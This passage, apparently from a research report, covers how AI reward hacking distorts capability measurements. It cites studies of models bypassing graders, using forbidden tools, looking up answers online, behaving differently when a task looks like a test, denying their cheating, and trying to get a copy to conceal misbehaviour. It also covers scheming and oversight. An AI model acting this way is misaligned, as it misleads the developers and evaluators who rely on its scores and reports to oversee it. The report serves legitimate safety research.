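Counting the 20 cheated tasks as failures gives the lowest possible score, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Discarding them gives 62.5%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on these tasks as on the other 80. If the model cheats mainly when it gets stuck, the 20 tasks are harder than average for it and 62.5% is too high. If it cheats whenever a loophole is available, regardless of difficulty, 62.5% may be about right, but it is too low if the loopholes are mostly in easy tasks.

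These limits hold only if the reviewers catch all the cheating. Suppose the model could have solved 6 of the 20 tasks honestly, so its real success rate is 56%. If the reviewers miss half of the cheating, they will record 60 honest successes, and even the strictest rule will give 60%. Wrongly flagging honest work lowers that score.

Scoring shortcuts as failures can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose an earlier checkpoint solves 50 tasks honestly and never cheats. A later one can solve 65 but takes a shortcut on 20 of them, leaving 45 honest successes. If the shortcuts count as failures, the later checkpoint appears to solve 5 fewer tasks than the earlier one, although it can solve 15 more.

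The safer scoring rule therefore depends on the decision. Someone who wants to claim that training worked should count cheating as failure. That score is not cautious when checking whether a model has acquired a dangerous skill, because it can hide the skill, so evaluators should plan for the higher score until they have better evidence. In a test of hacking skill, the cheating itself may also be evidence of the skill.

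None of the rules can recover the missing information. To get it, the developer has to close the loophole and run the tasks again. If the model then solves 6 of the 20, its score is 56%, which replaces the other three figures.

### Deciding what counts as cheating

All three rules also require someone to decide which runs cheated, and that decision can depend on how the task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. The prompt described this as an evaluation of the model's own ability, but a chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed using it in its final answer.

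Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Astra read the definition and did not use the engine in any of five further games. Five games is a small sample, but the change was large. At least some of the original behaviour may have come from an ambiguous instruction, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them among its abilities. That ambiguity is a weaker excuse for Astra's failure to mention the engine.

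METR warns that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can influence the rate of cheating. Stating the rules clearly makes the count of cheating attempts more meaningful, but the loophole stays open and a model can still break the rules to use it.

The program that operates an agent may accidentally include the answers in the agent's instructions. If the model uses them, the score is as inflated as if it had gone looking for the answers, but the run is not evidence that the model tends to cheat. An audit should count the two cases separately because they need different repairs. A leak in the operating program can affect every task, while other loopholes may affect only one.

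### How common exploitable tests are

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 exploitable tasks from popular public benchmarks for command-line agents. It includes 3,632 runs in which one of three leading models bypassed the grader, along with 2,352 legitimate solutions. The exploits were specific to individual tasks, so no single change to the shared testing software would have blocked them all.

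*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says the *Terminal Wrench* work implies that over 15% of tasks across five major benchmarks of this kind have exploitable graders. The prompts in those runs included an added passage encouraging the model to hack (*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, 2026), so the figure is better read as the share of tasks on which a model found a way to cheat when encouraged to, not as how often models cheat unprompted. A stronger model might well find ways to cheat on more tasks.

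Desai and colleagues measured unprompted cheating on 20 software tasks, such as building a C compiler, that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They tried to make the tasks hard to exploit. For instance, before accepting a task, they had an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and fixed any it found. They then ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, and scored each of the 1,300 runs for signs of cheating with help from a model judge.

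In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took a step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grader. None of these 132 submissions earned any reward. Such submissions came from 26.0% of GPT-5.5's runs, 22.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The researchers treat all the rates as lower bounds because their audit can't detect cheating that leaves no trace. For the same reason, the audit can't rule out that some exploits succeeded.

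Cheating can distort a score even when the test blocks every exploit. A blocked exploit scores zero, so *SWE-Marathon* in effect counts cheating as failure. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 52 of its 200 runs. If it could have solved the task without cheating in a fifth of those runs, its success rate would have been about five points higher, which is a lot on a benchmark where no system reached 30%.

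Models can also cheat on shorter tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three cases of GPT-5 solving a challenge by finding a solution online, one case of o3 doing so, and no cases among nine other models. In a test that NIST cites, Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, and model performance fell by about 15%.

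Developers can look for such flaws before using a benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of eight recurring flaws, compiled from past incidents. It also introduces BenchJack, which directs coding agents to audit benchmarks for possible exploits. But NIST cautions that no single repair suits every benchmark, since each repair has its own drawbacks.

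### Planted loopholes

Judging from a transcript whether a model cheated takes time, and the judgment can be wrong. Bercovich and colleagues found that a model judge was worse at telling exploits from honest runs when it couldn't see the reasoning of the model it was judging. The chance that it rated an exploit as more suspicious than an honest run fell from 97% to 92%.

One approach is to plant a loophole whose use software can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for 89 command-line tasks, using two common kinds of loophole: a hidden solution and readable tests. Every altered task has an original version, so a developer could compare a model's scores on the two, using the altered version to measure its tendency to cheat and the original to measure its ability to do the work. The method misses any exploit that the designers did not plant. To reduce the number of unknown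 loopholes, they started from a version of the benchmark in which reviewers had already revised 28 tasks.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) took a similar approach with programming problems, making it easy for agents to special-case the tests or edit the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this: hidden tests, a model judge and a check for edited files. The judge identified clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little to detection, though they are still useful for measuring skill.

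Measured rates of cheating vary widely, even between tests with similar aims. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents opportunities to cheat that could arise in ordinary work, such as skipping a verification step or guessing an answer from nearby data. Across 13 leading models, exploitation rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a planted loophole as a test. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of experiments with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On one task with a planted loophole, the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%).

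Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across all the planted loopholes, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. But it did exploit a public benchmark task whose flaws were accidental. The results are tentative, and one task can't establish a rate. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a model that rarely exploits planted loopholes will also rarely exploit accidental ones in a capability test.

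### Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

A model that behaves well because it thinks the grader wants good behaviour may act differently when it thinks the grader wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in July 2026. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines reward-seeking as a model's tendency to base its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

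The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks that implied opposite facts. In one experiment, the first copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority favors ordinary loops. That authority might be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often they used list comprehensions.

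If $f$ is the feature in question, $G_f$ means that the grader rewards it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers its opposite, then

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. Using a single copy of the model would not be enough, since it might write more list comprehensions merely because it had seen so much text about them, or because it treated whatever graders reward as what users want.

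The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from an o3 training run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap stayed small when the choice was between two authorities other than the grader, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't complete the task without that tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task at all costs. This belief had much less effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour.

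To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points in the ordinary model to 86 in the version trained to hack. It rose far less for Kimi K2.5, in which the training had produced weaker hacking behaviour.

The study measured coding style and honesty, so it doesn't show that reward-seeking models look for loopholes in held-out tests. The researchers point out that a model can hack through a narrow habit without thinking about the grader, and can seek reward without hacking. The o3 results come from a single training run, but they suggest that training may still affect how a model behaves on a test even when the test's tasks and grader were kept out of training. If the model has learned to work out what a grader rewards, it can do the same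 with a new grader.

### Less cheating or better concealment

The most recent models appear to cheat less. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which reports how often agents cheated in 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

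The models differed by developer as well as age, and the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of cheating. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates therefore don't show how often a model would exploit a flawed grader in a capability test.

METR anticipated results like these when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that telling real improvement from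 concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally have before a release.

OpenAI faced the same ambiguity with o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs late in reinforcement learning and in 0.7% of runs in the released version. The share of runs in which it reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

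Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't resolve the question either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit it when asked.

If a developer knows of a loophole, comparing scores with it open and closed can reveal cheating that reviewers miss. Suppose a model scores 70% with the loophole open and 56% with it closed, and reviewers find no cheating in either case. If closing the loophole didn't otherwise change the tasks, and the difference is too large to be chance, the model was probably using the loophole without leaving visible evidence.

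## Judging capability while training is under way

Developers can seldom close every loophole and rerun every test while a model is still training. They usually have the reward for every step and held-out scores for a few checkpoints, and must use these to decide whether to continue, stop or look more closely. Comparing the rewards with the held-out scores rules out many explanations that either leaves open on its own.

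### Reading the two scores together

In this table, "flat" means any change is smaller than the margin of error, so a small test gives more flat results than a large one.

| Reward | Held-out score | Likely explanations | Next check | What to report meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | A real gain, or a flaw that training and test share, or test tasks the model has seen before | Audit accepted answers in both; check for contamination | The held-out gain and its margin of error |
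| Up | Flat | Hacking, a learned format, a skill that helps only on the trained tasks, or a test that is too small or too easy | Audit accepted attempts at both checkpoints | A higher reward, with no gain detected on new tasks |
| Up | Down | Hacking in place of honest work, cheating that the test scores as failure, or loss of other skills | Read the newly failed attempts; rerun them with loopholes closed | A lower score, but not yet a loss of skill |
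| Flat | Up | Harder training tasks, correct work that the grader rejects, a reward near its ceiling, or cheating on the test | Audit rejected attempts; run both checkpoints on one fixed set of training tasks | The held-out gain; if the skill is dangerous, assume it is real until checked |
| Flat | Flat | No learning, or learning that both measures miss | Try easier and harder tasks, more attempts and a better prompt | No gain detected, with the smallest gain the test could have found |

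When the training reward and the test score both rise, the model has probably improved, though the reward may overstate the improvement. The main exception is when the training and test graders share a flaw, as they did in the runs by Yoon and colleagues.

When reward rises but the held-out score stays flat, the model may be hacking, or it may have learned something real but narrow, such as the conventions of one software project. If an audit finds that most of the newly accepted attempts are correct, the gain is genuine, and the developer can report it as a gain on the trained tasks.

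A fall in the held-out score is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost a skill or merely stopped using it, as may have happened with Phi-4-mini.

The quickest explanation to check for a flat reward is a change in the tasks, because the developer knows when it made one.

### An invented run

Suppose a developer is training a model to find security flaws in software. The developer has a held-out test of 300 tasks and knows that, at the start of training, the grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones.

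| Step | Reward | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

From the reward alone, the run would seem to be going very well. Correcting for the grader's initial error rates gives a success rate of 40% at the start, 65% at step 200 and 88% at step 400. On these figures, the last checkpoint is by far the best and it makes sense to keep training.

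The held-out scores show improvement only over the first 200 steps. From step 0 to step 200, the model gains 45 tasks, or 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points even without pairing the results by task. At step 400, it solves 12 tasks that it failed at step 200 and fails 15 that it had solved, a net change of −1 point. The margin of error is 3.4 points, so the test does not establish a gain or a loss.

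The developer then audits 200 accepted and 100 rejected attempts from each checkpoint.

| Step | Wrong among 200 accepted | Correct among 100 rejected | Success rate on training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 7 | 40% |
| 200 | 24 | 6 | 55% |
| 400 | 64 | 5 | 55% |

The last column is the sum of correct accepted work and correct rejected work. At step 400, for example, it is 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 0.55.

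The audit shows why the two scores separated. The reward rose by 0.21 in the first 200 steps, and about 0.17 of that came from correct work. It rose by another 0.20 in the next 200 steps, but less than 0.02 of that came from correct work. The rest came from wrong attempts that the grader accepted, which means that the false-acceptance rate had climbed from 5% to more than 50%. The audit also rules out any large effect from the model learning a narrow skill useful only on the trained tasks, though it could have missed a difference of up to about six points between the last two checkpoints.

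If the developer wants a useful model, the step 200 checkpoint is the better one to evaluate in full. It does as well as the step 400 checkpoint on both sets of tasks and hacks much less. It is also the better checkpoint for resuming training once the developer has fixed the grader, and the wrong attempts from step 400 can serve as examples for fixing it. If the new grader rejects every hack, the reward at step 200 will drop from 0.60 to about 0.53, even though the model is the same. A held-out score for step 300 would also help, since the model may have peaked between the two checkpoints.

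If the developer is worried about a dangerous skill, it should evaluate step 400 as well. Suppose reviewers flagged 24 of that checkpoint's 300 held-out attempts as cheating and counted them as failures, which is the strictest scoring rule. Without the loopholes, the model might have solved all 24 honestly, raising its score from 0.54 to 0.62. Only a rerun with the loopholes closed would show how many it can solve.

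The audit takes 900 checks, or 150 hours at ten minutes each. A developer could save time by routinely auditing 30 or so accepted attempts and doing the larger audit only when the number of wrong ones jumps. Thirty would normally be enough to notice a change from 12% to 32%, though not to measure it well.

### The two costs of error at a threshold

Some developers name in advance, in their safety frameworks, the capabilities they would consider intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A developer that tracks such a capability during training can make two mistakes.

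A developer who relies on the training reward can raise a false alarm, because hacking inflates the reward. Suppose the threshold in the invented run is a success rate of 60%. At step 200, the developer would have put the rate at 65% and concluded that the model had passed the threshold, when the measured rate was 55%. It might then pause the run, delay a release or restrict what legitimate users can do. After several false alarms, its staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

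A developer who relies on the training reward can also miss a model crossing a capability threshold. If the grader starts to reject more correct work, the model's success rate can rise past the threshold while the reward stays flat, and nobody would have a reason to check. The developer might then keep giving the model wide access to its own systems, protect the model's files too lightly against theft, or release the model.

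These mistakes usually differ in how easily the developer can undo them. A few days of testing can correct a false alarm, but nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied. The developer should therefore test on much weaker evidence than it would need to stop a run. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $K$ the cost of a full evaluation, $d$ the chance that the evaluation detects a real crossing, and $L$ the harm that detection would prevent. The evaluation is worth its cost if

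$$p > \frac{K}{dL}$$

If an evaluation costs \$200,000 and has a detection rate of 80%, and the preventable harm $L$ is \$50 million, the developer should test whenever $p$ is above 0.5%. If a pause costs \$5 million and would prevent the same harm, the developer should pause only when $p$ is above 10%. Nobody knows $p$ or $L$ with any precision, and the calculation ignores the cost of acting on a wrong evaluation. But the two thresholds are far enough apart that, even if the numbers changed a lot, testing would still be justified at a lower $p$ than pausing.

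The held-out score has its own uncertainty, which matters near the threshold. A score of 55% on 300 tasks has a 95% interval that extends to almost 61%, so the developer can't rule out that the model has already crossed a 60% threshold. A developer that waits for the measured score to reach the threshold will miss about half of the models whose true score is exactly at the threshold. Starting the full evaluation at a lower warning level is safer.

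### What the reward is still good for

Training produces the reward at every step, so monitoring it takes almost no extra work. A sudden jump, whatever its cause, is a good reason to read some of the model's attempts and run a test. But a developer that tests only when the reward moves will never test a run in which it stays flat, where hidden skill is most likely to go unnoticed. One workable rule is to test whenever the reward has risen by 0.10 since the last test, and also every 100 steps regardless.

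An audited reward is also evidence about the trained tasks. In some respects it is better evidence than a held-out score, and one could reasonably rely on it more than this report has so far suggested.

Held-out tests are slow, noisy and few. Those that measure danger most directly can be the slowest. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators compare how often they succeed. No developer could repeat that every hundred steps. The training reward, by contrast, is averaged over a huge number of attempts. DeepSeek's run scored a total of 512 attempts at 32 questions in each step, so 50 steps cover 25,600 attempts at 1,600 questions. For a reward near 0.5, the margin of error on the average is between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, depending on how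 much attempts at the same question agree. A test of 300 tasks has a margin of 5.7 points.

An audit adds little uncertainty if the grader is good. If the reward is 0.80 and auditors find 4 wrong answers among 200 accepted ones, the audit adds a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points to the estimate of correct work. In Zhang's experiment on short Python problems, the hacked share stayed steady and the rise in reward mostly reflected real improvement.

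More attempts reduce random error but not bias. In the invented run, averaging the reward over fifty steps around step 400 would still give roughly 0.80, and the small margin of error would make that wrong figure look reliable. Zhang found that the hacked share was steady by rescoring the programs with stronger tests. Without such a check, a developer can't know whether the hacked share is steady in its own run. Audits provide that check, but only for the training tasks. Even a perfect audit can't show whether a model that finds flaws in its training programs would find them in other software.

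Developers who want to rely more on the reward therefore need to audit the grader more. Once they have audited it, they can use the reward to follow progress on the trained tasks between held-out tests, as long as they repeat the audit when the reward jumps or the tasks change. They still need the held-out test to make a claim about general ability or a decision at a safety threshold.

### Promises to test, and outside checks

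The safety policies that METR compared include tests during training, but a promise to test can require very little of a developer unless it specifies the test. In the invented run, a developer could keep such a promise by testing once at step 100, or by reporting the score at step 400 without mentioning that it had counted 24 cheating attempts as failures. A more useful commitment would state the longest permitted gap between tests, the score that triggers a full evaluation, and how cheating is handled. It would also require an audit of the grader before anyone cited the reward as evidence that a skill was absent.

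Outsiders normally see only the finished model, or one close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that independent organisations also examine how the developer trained the model. Apollo Research defines a training-run assessment as an in-depth analysis of the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage. It can cover checkpoints, the model's attempts, the tasks and graders, and the developer's responses to warning signs.

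The proposal aims to detect scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training but hide them by the end. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether this will happen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The proposal does not cover other uses of the assessments, but the same access would help an outsider judge capability.

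| Type of assessment | What the outsider examines | Possible use in judging capability |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | The model's behaviour at several points in training | An independent held-out score for each checkpoint |
| Data inspection | Training examples, tasks, graders and the model's attempts | An audit of accepted and rejected attempts |
| Process review | The developer's record of what it noticed and what it changed | Finding out which jumps in reward followed a new grader or new tasks |

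Checkpoint evaluations are the easiest to start. An outside evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or the developer can give the evaluator direct access to the checkpoints, which lets the evaluator ask follow-up questions. Neither arrangement shows how much of the reward came from hacking, because the evaluator doesn't see the training attempts.

Data inspections would reveal it, but they expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as the details of an algorithm. Outsiders can work with the first kind on the developer's own computers, with limits on how much data can leave. Protecting the second kind depends on confidentiality agreements. To build trust, the developer and the inspectors could begin with an old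 training run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Steps 200 to 400 of the invented run would be a natural choice.

Process reviews would address a problem that no single checkpoint can reveal. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until signs of bad behaviour disappear, each adjustment may be reasonable, but together they can select for a model that merely doesn't show those signs. The same could happen if the developer consulted a hacking detector after every change.

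Apollo Research expects these assessments to add no delay, since they can run alongside training. It is less hopeful that developers will welcome them as help with debugging, because developers know their own systems better and already have good reason to find reward hacking that hinders training. They have less reason to find hacking that makes a dangerous skill seem weaker than it is. Apollo Research has an interest in the proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. It acknowledges that nobody yet has a proven method for finding scheming, even with full access.

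### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether a different number from training could serve as a limit on capability. That number measures how well a model predicts text, and it has nothing to do with the reward in reinforcement learning. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gives each one probability $p_i$ after reading those before it, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

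A lower value is better. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss when they measure it on a base model, which has finished its initial training on text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they understood their models well enough and could monitor them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

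OpenAI also published its models' scores on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The scores had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Perplexity on unseen text avoids some of the problems with reward, because there is no grader to fool and the same text can be used for different models. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't measure what that stage adds. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.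 Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound.

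Kaplan also argues that developers could evade such a limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting the first stage of training would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

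Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Across 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under an actual cap, because developers would put all their effort into the methods it didn't restrict. A cap might then slow progress by less.

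Kaplan would have companies keep sharing loss figures but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors in the companies to verify the results. The capability score would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but a model that has learned to cheat during that training may also cheat on the benchmarks used to calculate the score. The auditors would therefore need to see the model's individual attempts as well as its total scores.
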